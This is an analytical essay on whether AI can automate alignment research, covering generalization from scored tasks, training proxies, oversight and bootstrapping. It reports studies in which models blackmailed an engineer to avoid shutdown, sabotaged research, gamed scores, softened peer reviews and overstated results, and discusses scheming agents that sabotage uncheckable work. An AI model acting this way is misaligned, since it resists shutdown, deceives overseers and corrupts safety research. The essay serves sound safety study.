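A laboratory could train an AI on research tasks that have reliable scores and hope that its skill generalizes to research that nobody can score. If the skill did generalize, people could train an AI to do the hardest work without having to judge that work.

For skill on checkable research to be useful on research that is hard to check, both the ability to do good research and the disposition to use it honestly have to carry over. Suppose an agent has learned to do well on hundreds of scored problems, and a laboratory asks it to design an experiment that would show whether a model is honest. An agent that lacks the ability may not realize that its test mistakes forgetfulness for dishonesty, while one that lacks the disposition may realize this and keep quiet because the test looks convincing. A reviewer would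 see the same flawed test in both cases. More training in research skills might help an agent that lacks ability, but an agent with the wrong disposition could get better at hiding flaws.

An agent's performance on scored tasks tells us little about what it is trying to do. As long as the score is reliable, an agent that tries to solve the problem will behave the same way as one that only tries to get a high score. They behave differently when the score is wrong or missing, as it is in research that is hard to check.

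### The case for the bet

Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 podcast interview for an optimistic view they attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if developers keep extending reinforcement learning to more kinds of mostly checkable tasks, the resulting skills will generalize to other work, including fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. This is plausible because the two kinds of task have a lot in common. An agent that has learned to debug code, plan a week of experiments and distrust a lucky result could use all of these skills in a study of honesty.

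Models are already good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is easy to supervise. People recognize a clear paragraph when they see one, so developers can train models on human ratings of writing, or on the models' own criticism of it. The researchers think this training explains models' skill at writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does. If so, that skill is little evidence that the bet will succeed on tasks where human ratings are systematically wrong, though it isn't evidence that the bet will fail either.

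Carlsmith thinks AI may well learn to do hard-to-evaluate work by training on tasks with clear measures of success until it has general abilities that transfer. He worries that this could require a much more powerful and general AI than other routes would, and that such an AI is more likely to be scheming. AI might then become able to do alignment research only when people have less reason to trust it.

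The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence about whether ability carries over. Claude Opus 5 chose machine learning experiments about half as efficiently when it had no score to optimize, and it was close to guessing when it judged safety proposals. But these results come from one model on different tasks, so they do not show what training on scored tasks adds. A direct test would give one copy of a model extra training on scored research, then test both that copy and the original on fuzzy research with known answers.

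The training methods that agents discovered in the study by Chen and colleagues carried over to larger models and to audits unlike the original benchmarks. That is a good sign for the methods, but an agent can find a method that works in many settings without being good at other kinds of research.

### Training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which people want an agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to score. Developers train the agent on the proxy in the hope that its skill carries over to the true task. In their main example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

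The evaluations may not measure honesty. In an invented example, an evaluation tests 100 models, 60 honest and 40 dishonest. Thirty of the dishonest models recognize the test and behave well, so they pass along with the 60 honest ones. The evaluation is therefore right about 70 models, the 60 honest ones and the 10 dishonest ones that fail. The table compares two agents that try to predict the results.

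| What the agent predicts | Score on the proxy | Share of models whose honesty it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation's result for each model | 100% | 70% |
| Whether each model is really honest | 70% | 100% |

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations it is based on. Training on the proxy would favour an agent that reproduces the mistakes in those evaluations.

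This limits what the score can show, but the agent may learn more than the score rewards. To predict that 30 dishonest models will pass, it may have to work out that they recognize the test, and anyone designing a better test would want to know that. However, the training doesn't reward the agent for telling people about the flaw or for avoiding it in its own designs, so the agent could learn to find such flaws without becoming disposed to do either.

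The laboratory cannot easily find out whether this has happened. It could ask the trained agent to design an honesty experiment, but somebody would have to judge the design. If people could do that reliably, they could have trained the agent on the true task instead of a proxy.

Skill also has to carry over from training to real use, where the agent will meet unfamiliar models and questions. Bowkis and colleagues are less concerned about this, because developers can keep training the agent on its real work. That would help the agent stay good at the proxy, but it would not correct a proxy that was wrong from the start.

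They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict when skill will transfer, without measuring it on the true task. Or they could get better at judging the true task, perhaps through scalable oversight. A laboratory whose oversight method is good but takes a lot of resources might still train on a less demanding proxy and use the oversight method only to check that the skill had carried over.

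### From easier problems to harder ones

Carlsmith is more hopeful that experiments can show how AI generalizes. He distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and peer review. Similarly, if researchers know how an AI's behaviour on checkable tasks relates to its behaviour on other tasks, they can have some confidence in work they cannot check.

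In his example, people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. The first weak-to-strong experiments used a version of this approach, and their mixed results show that success on one kind of task may not predict success on another.

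Researchers could study disposition in the same way. They might train an agent to report every run in short experiments, whose logs are easy to check, and give it much longer experiments without rewarding it for complete reports. They could then pay people to check the long logs line by line to see whether the agent had started leaving out inconvenient runs.

Carlsmith expects to learn a huge amount from such work, provided the AI is not manipulating the evidence. Researchers could use other AIs to look for patterns in a model's behaviour across many situations and to see how different kinds of training change those patterns.

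The approach can only test models on tasks that somebody can score, so it leaves the last step, to research that nobody can score, untested. A level 3 physics problem is the same sort of problem as one at level 2, but deciding whether an honesty experiment applies to a future model may be a different kind of task from scorable research. If so, a steady record on increasingly hard scorable tasks would be a poor guide to how well a model makes that decision.

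Scheming is a more serious obstacle. A scheming agent that can tell which work people can check might do that work honestly and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith accepts that his approach fails in this case. He hopes that tools for examining a model's internals can help, even if they can only rule out certain kinds of deception.

He also considers training an AI to imitate a top alignment researcher, so that people could trust its answers even when they could not check them. It is unclear whether this would work, because the AI would learn from the researcher's work and not from the thinking behind it. Any one researcher may also have produced too little work for the AI to learn from.

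### Tests with hidden answers

Experimenters can imitate uncheckable research by choosing questions whose answers they know but the AI's supervisors do not. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to get the model to reproduce those results, and the experimenters would check whether the physicists had succeeded.

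Bowkis and colleagues would also compare training proxies on research that people finished after a model's training cutoff, which they suggest for testing oversight methods too. An experiment along these lines might go as follows:

1. The experimenters collect finished projects, including early notes, meeting records and code.
2. They train copies of the model on different proxies and leave one copy without extra training.
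3. They give each copy the early material from a project and ask what to try next, or what a result implies.
4. They compare the answers with what the project eventually found.

If a copy that had practised predicting evaluation results did better than the untrained copy, it would have learned something useful about real research from the proxy. If it did no better, the laboratory would find that out before relying on the proxy for a decision about safety.

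The newest models have the fewest suitable projects, because little research has been completed since their training cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, though a weaker model might not generalize in the same way. Carlsmith mentions training new models only on data from before an earlier date, which would be much more expensive.

As with tests of debate, finished projects provide answers only to questions that later work settled. They cannot show whether an agent is right when it predicts that a probe will work on a model far more capable than any that exists.

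Conceptual research has even fewer known answers, but Carlsmith suggests several ways to test it. Experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. They could also build a simulated society, have an AI predict its future or the effects of a policy, and then run the simulation to check the prediction. This would supply as many answers as the experimenters wanted, though skill at predicting a toy society might not carry over to the real one.

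### Teaching Claude to give reasons

The most detailed evidence on disposition comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that models would sometimes do serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

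They began by training the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, with answers in which the AI did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little, but training worked much better when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation. They then tried training on dilemmas less similar to the tests, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
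|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. Its effect also carried over further, to a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall on that assessment, while training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour.

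Anthropic had already seen a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. A laboratory that trained its agents on existing honesty evaluations would run the same risk.

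The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, then rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, training on the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. The researchers also tried selecting near-copies with the reward model from Claude's normal training, but the results were worse than when they only removed the answers with bad behaviour. They believe the reward model was a poor measure of how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

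Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. A large enough set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was meant to make the model less harmful. Reinforcement learning on scored research would be a harder test of whether the benefit lasts, because it could reward cheating.

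The original problem was itself a failure of generalization. Kutasov and colleagues now think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had it act as an agent with tools. Its skills carried over to the new setting better than its good behaviour did. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations, where the model had no use for them, made it improve somewhat faster on the tests. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

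These results are encouraging for one half of the bet because they show that a disposition can spread well beyond the situations in which a model learned it, at least if the training explains why some actions are better than others. But everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the researchers could tell whether the training had worked. Anthropic can also write down that an agent should report inconvenient results, though nobody can specify in advance which results matter for judging the next model. This sort of training is therefore less likely to give models the ability that fuzzy research needs.

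Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged it. This is a serious limitation for a plan based on scored research, since agents found ways to game the score in both of Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers. Besides teaching the model good habits, the laboratory would have to make sure that the scored tasks did not reward cheating.

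### Mixed results elsewhere

OpenAI had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies midtraining, which is extra training on documents between a model's initial training on general text and the later training that makes it a useful assistant. Documents expected to make a model less aligned did make it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. It also did not extend to more realistic tests of conversations and agents, where models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same.

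The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's success with documents may depend on details that others would find hard to reproduce.

In a more successful OpenAI experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on a range of alignment tests. OpenAI did not release the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, made their own and tried to repeat the result on open models. It worked on a 20-billion-parameter model, which improved in subject areas left out of training and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that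 their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Bad dispositions can spread too. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which training on insecure code made language models notably misaligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a case closer to alignment research. When AI agents asked other agents to review their work, they sometimes gave instructions that led to gentler reviews. The author's guess is that training had given the agents a general habit of playing down problems. Some agents also wrote reports that convinced reviewers the work had achieved things it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for that kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, but if the guess is right, training on checkable work taught the agents a habit that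 does the most damage in work that is hard to check.

Newer models still have such problems. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring. Such labeling is a routine task in safety research, and people would be unlikely to check every label.

Seven months after the work on teaching Claude reasons, Lindsey (2026) summarized Anthropic's experience less hopefully in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, where the most obvious training data also failed to generalize and the researchers had to try many alternatives before they found data that did. They could recognize success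 because they had tests that were kept separate from training.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. If an agent dropped some runs from an experiment, the agent's notes might therefore not explain why. Lindsey's team is working on ways to look for such explanations in the model's internal activity instead.

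## Must scalable oversight come before automated alignment research?

AI agents have already done useful alignment research, so AI can help before anyone solves scalable oversight. People may still need a solution before they can train AI to do the fuzzy parts of the research well. The strongest case is for needing one before people rely on an AI's verdict that a more capable system is safe.

### Getting useful help

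In his January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike asks whether progress on hard fuzzy tasks is critical for automating alignment research, which is itself a hard fuzzy task. He answers "Not necessarily". His team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for such tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess was that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had known answers, so its methods had little to improve.

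His main reason is that researchers can make much of the work measurable. They can use PGR to score weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits to score the alignment of released models, and automated red teaming to score defences against misaligned models. For other problems, he suggests writing a grading guide, letting agents optimize against it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat. He also thinks agents could make up for poor research taste by making many attempts and replicating results repeatedly.

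Anthropic's later experiments on scored problems support the first part of this argument, since the agents made real progress even though they also cheated. The argument about taste is weaker, because someone still has to recognize which results are interesting, and replicating a result does not correct a bad measure.

AI can save a lot of time even if people still make the decisions that require research taste. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. In the comments on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, one reader estimated that AI could speed up safety work five to ten times without having any interesting ideas, just by doing week-long machine learning tasks cheaply and quickly.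 Another reader doubted that such tasks make up enough of the work. They would have to make up 80% of it for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one, even if the AI did them instantly. People would also need time to understand the AI's experiments.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) argues that judgement is a tighter bottleneck than execution. He divides research into four categories and expects AI to automate them at very different speeds.

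| Type of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, with no obvious barrier soon |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain, but no large jump within 18 months |
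| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa writes that three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 ways to define a problem, but he thinks a person still has to recognize which one captures the original worry. He admits that there is very little quantitative evidence about this ability, and that a better way to check claims about alignment could suddenly make the work easier to automate. If he is right, good judgement matters more as experiments become easier to run, because a laboratory can now run hundreds of them on a badly chosen question.

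### Teaching AI the fuzzy parts

Leike wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team trusts more than itself. He expects alignment researchers to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field. If research taste proves hard to automate, he suggests training models on examples of it.

Bowkis and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that agents have to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, because a laboratory might deploy a misaligned AI before it discovers a mistake in the safety assessment. They do not expect ordinary human feedback to produce such agents, since people's judgement on these tasks is systematically wrong. Better procedures might help a little, such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary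 of what others think. But Bowkis and colleagues expect people to need more powerful oversight methods or a reliable way to predict generalization.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding a piece of research. Leike's colleagues could follow every step of the cheating experiment described earlier and still misjudge whether its result applies to the next model.

Leike also treats better oversight as a way to automate more of the research. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) explained that his team had given its automated researchers a scalable oversight problem because most alignment research is not very crisp, and progress on this problem would let them work on fuzzier ones, where people can provide only weak supervision. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much AI can do before oversight improves, rather than about whether better oversight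 would be useful.

People might also be able to teach AI the fuzzy parts without judging its final answers. Clymer proposes rewarding AI for how well it investigates a question, including how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would use questions they have few preconceptions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. A laboratory could then have several of these agents research and debate a harder question, such as whether to deploy a model.

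This might produce an AI with better opinions than its graders, or one that is just good at looking reasonable. Clymer accepts that the method would fail if an agent mainly sought approval. He suggests testing the method by withholding everything published after 2020 and checking whether the agents rediscover later results. As with training proxies, this test works only for questions that somebody has since answered. People may therefore be able to teach AI some fuzzy skills without scalable oversight, but would have trouble telling whether they had succeeded.

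### Automating experiments first

Carlsmith takes a middle position. He would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can judge partly by its experimental results, and then use it to improve the oversight of conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could test hundreds of versions of debate on questions with known answers and invent new oversight methods. They could also study how models generalize and develop better tools for examining their internals. People could then use the best methods to evaluate arguments that no experiment can settle.

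This order makes sense only if people can build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing much of it themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can. He compares it to building an AI that does physics, which may not require its developers to do much physics. But he notes that deciding whether such an AI is safe would still take some conceptual work, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk.

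A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that experiments are full of conceptual errors too. Scientists may propose elaborate explanations for a puzzling result when one of their measurements depends on an unnoticed false assumption. The cheating experiment would have this problem if it counted only edits to the test files as cheating. The commenter expects some of Carlsmith's own examples of good empirical research to contain such errors.

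The objection shows that a laboratory cannot postpone all difficult judgements until it has better oversight. It does not refute Carlsmith's plan, because experiments can also reveal false assumptions. An agent that tried several definitions of cheating might find that the method worked under only one, which would give a reviewer reason to ask why.

### The apparent circle

It is hard to see how people could begin if they need AI to develop better oversight but need better oversight to trust the AI. Carlsmith himself has raised a version of this problem, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). He writes that AI able to help substantially with safety would "also be in a position to disempower humanity". Such AI would therefore need to be substantially aligned before people could use it safely. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Alignment bootstrapping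 is dangerous*, argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they cannot solve it themselves and are relying on an untried technique.

The usual answer is bootstrapping, which *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes as starting with an initial alignment method and using the resulting AI to find a better one. This avoids circularity if the first AI needs less oversight than the AI it helps to align. People can already check a score on a small model, and the oversight methods they find that way may later let them check something harder.

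Yudkowsky doubts that this produces better judgement than people started with. In the comments on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he imagines that in 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would tell it if its expectation of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. But whenever Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to find its own mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who said AI was even less risky than the funder thought. Training an AI on these judges' decisions would teach it to reassure them.

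Clymer replied with a deliberately simple scheme. Developers would build an AI that imitates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of that AI would build one that imitates him working for six months, and later AIs would extend this to twelve months and eventually decades. Each AI would have to judge a successor only slightly different from itself. Another commenter objected that several people with three months each cannot always do what one person can do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had meant it to show how safety could persist through many steps.

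Whether safety survives depends on how much of each AI's error reaches the next. Let e be the amount of error in one generation, r the share of it that the next generation inherits, and d the new error added at each step. Then

e(next) = r × e + d

The value of r is 0.5 if each generation corrects half of the error it inherits, 1 if it corrects none, and above 1 if it makes the inherited error worse. The table uses invented numbers, starts with no error, and compares ten steps that each add one unit of error with twenty smaller steps that each add half a unit.

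| Share of error inherited (r) | Error after 10 steps | Error after 20 smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 93 |

Small steps therefore help only if each generation corrects some of what it inherits. Small steps may make correction easier, since an agent can probably judge a slightly more capable successor better than a much more capable one. Clymer suggests using a varied population of AIs that go wrong in different ways and can notice one another's mistakes.

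An error that none of the AIs can detect will pass through every step. Suppose the agent that drops timed-out runs also writes the training tasks for its successor. The successor may learn that dropping those runs is normal, and an even more capable AI trained on its work would have no reason to flag the practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar "false confidence trap" in a theoretical model of AI checking AI. When the AI and its checker share errors, checking looks cheap and reliable, so companies deploy more AI while its alignment deteriorates.

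Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) calls the favourable case a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI in this basin is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects, so it need not be perfect. The post estimates that such AIs, if they start in good enough condition, would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. But it acknowledges that it is unclear how hard that starting condition would be to achieve. It also sets aside scheming, which it treats as a separate and large part of the problem.

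### Relying on AI's verdict

People can use an AI's experiments while still questioning its conclusions. But if they rely on its judgment that a more capable system is safe, they have to trust both its ability and its honesty on a question they cannot settle themselves. A scheming AI could withhold or spoil research and try to hide it, so people would need stronger checks than those that catch honest mistakes. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they had no standard test of whether an AI was ready to do alignment research.

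Some researchers no longer think people have to get alignment right the first time. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough. He argues that progress is smooth and that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, so developers can learn from repeated failures. If he is right, a laboratory could sometimes recover from a mistaken verdict, and Bowkis and colleagues' standard would be too strict.

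Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks developers can learn little about the hardest problems from their success so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. But he points out that people can still understand what these models do by reading the records of their work, so developers have not yet had to supervise a system smarter than they are. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because they often wrote down their bad intentions.

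He is most concerned about training AI to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a company. This could reward an AI for gathering resources and power. If the AI developed goals of its own, it might behave well during training to protect them. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%, and he still considers it the most serious threat of its kind. He thinks developers have hardly encountered the problem because they have done little training of this sort, but that they are moving towards such training.

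Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but gives four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts:

- AI will take over the research gradually, so people may still have to do much of it when the hard problems arrive.
- Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems first.
- People who have not worked on the problems cannot tell what the AI should do or give it useful feedback.
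- The AI may need more time than a race between companies allows.

The third reason applies most directly to AI's verdicts, because a team that has never tried to find hidden goals in a model will struggle to judge an AI's report that it found none. Hubinger also calls for oversight that still works when the answers aren't known, which people would need to check such a report. The case for having oversight before relying on AI is therefore strong, unless people can use other evidence to check the AI's reports.

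### Other grounds for trust

If Resolution or another group proved that a training method was safe under realistic assumptions, people would have less need to judge the AI's informal arguments. But somebody would still have to choose the right definitions, and Africa says that defining what it means for one model to align the next depends on human judgement.

People can also base their trust in an AI on how developers made it. Hubinger hopes developers can test a complete training process on models deliberately made misaligned, and then use it on a more capable model whose behaviour they cannot fully evaluate. This would replace some oversight of the finished model, though the training process would probably include a lot of AI oversight. The approach would depend on the test models going wrong in the same ways as the more capable model.

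A third option is for human researchers to keep making the most important judgements. Africa recommends hiring people with good research taste and building tools that let them direct large amounts of AI work. Redwood Research similarly suggests that people could make the strategic decisions until AI can do so safely, though it expects human labour to become uncompetitive soon after that. This avoids relying on AI's verdict, but it still relies on human judgement, which may be wrong in the ways Bowkis and colleagues describe.

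*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that people may also stop paying attention if the early results are good. Its author proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI work, without telling them it was faulty, to see whether they noticed. If they missed simple flaws, we would have little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones. The author has not run the experiment and no longer thinks the original design would mostly work.

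Slowing AI development would give people more time to build oversight or do the research themselves. Redwood Research would much prefer this to handing over the work in a rush. Carlsmith also considers a long global pause, or using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains, which could do alignment research at high speed. He thinks it would be unwise to count on either, or on alignment turning out to be easy. Automating the research could shorten the slowdown needed, but he still considers extra time extremely valuable, because doing the research during very fast AI progress would be dangerous.
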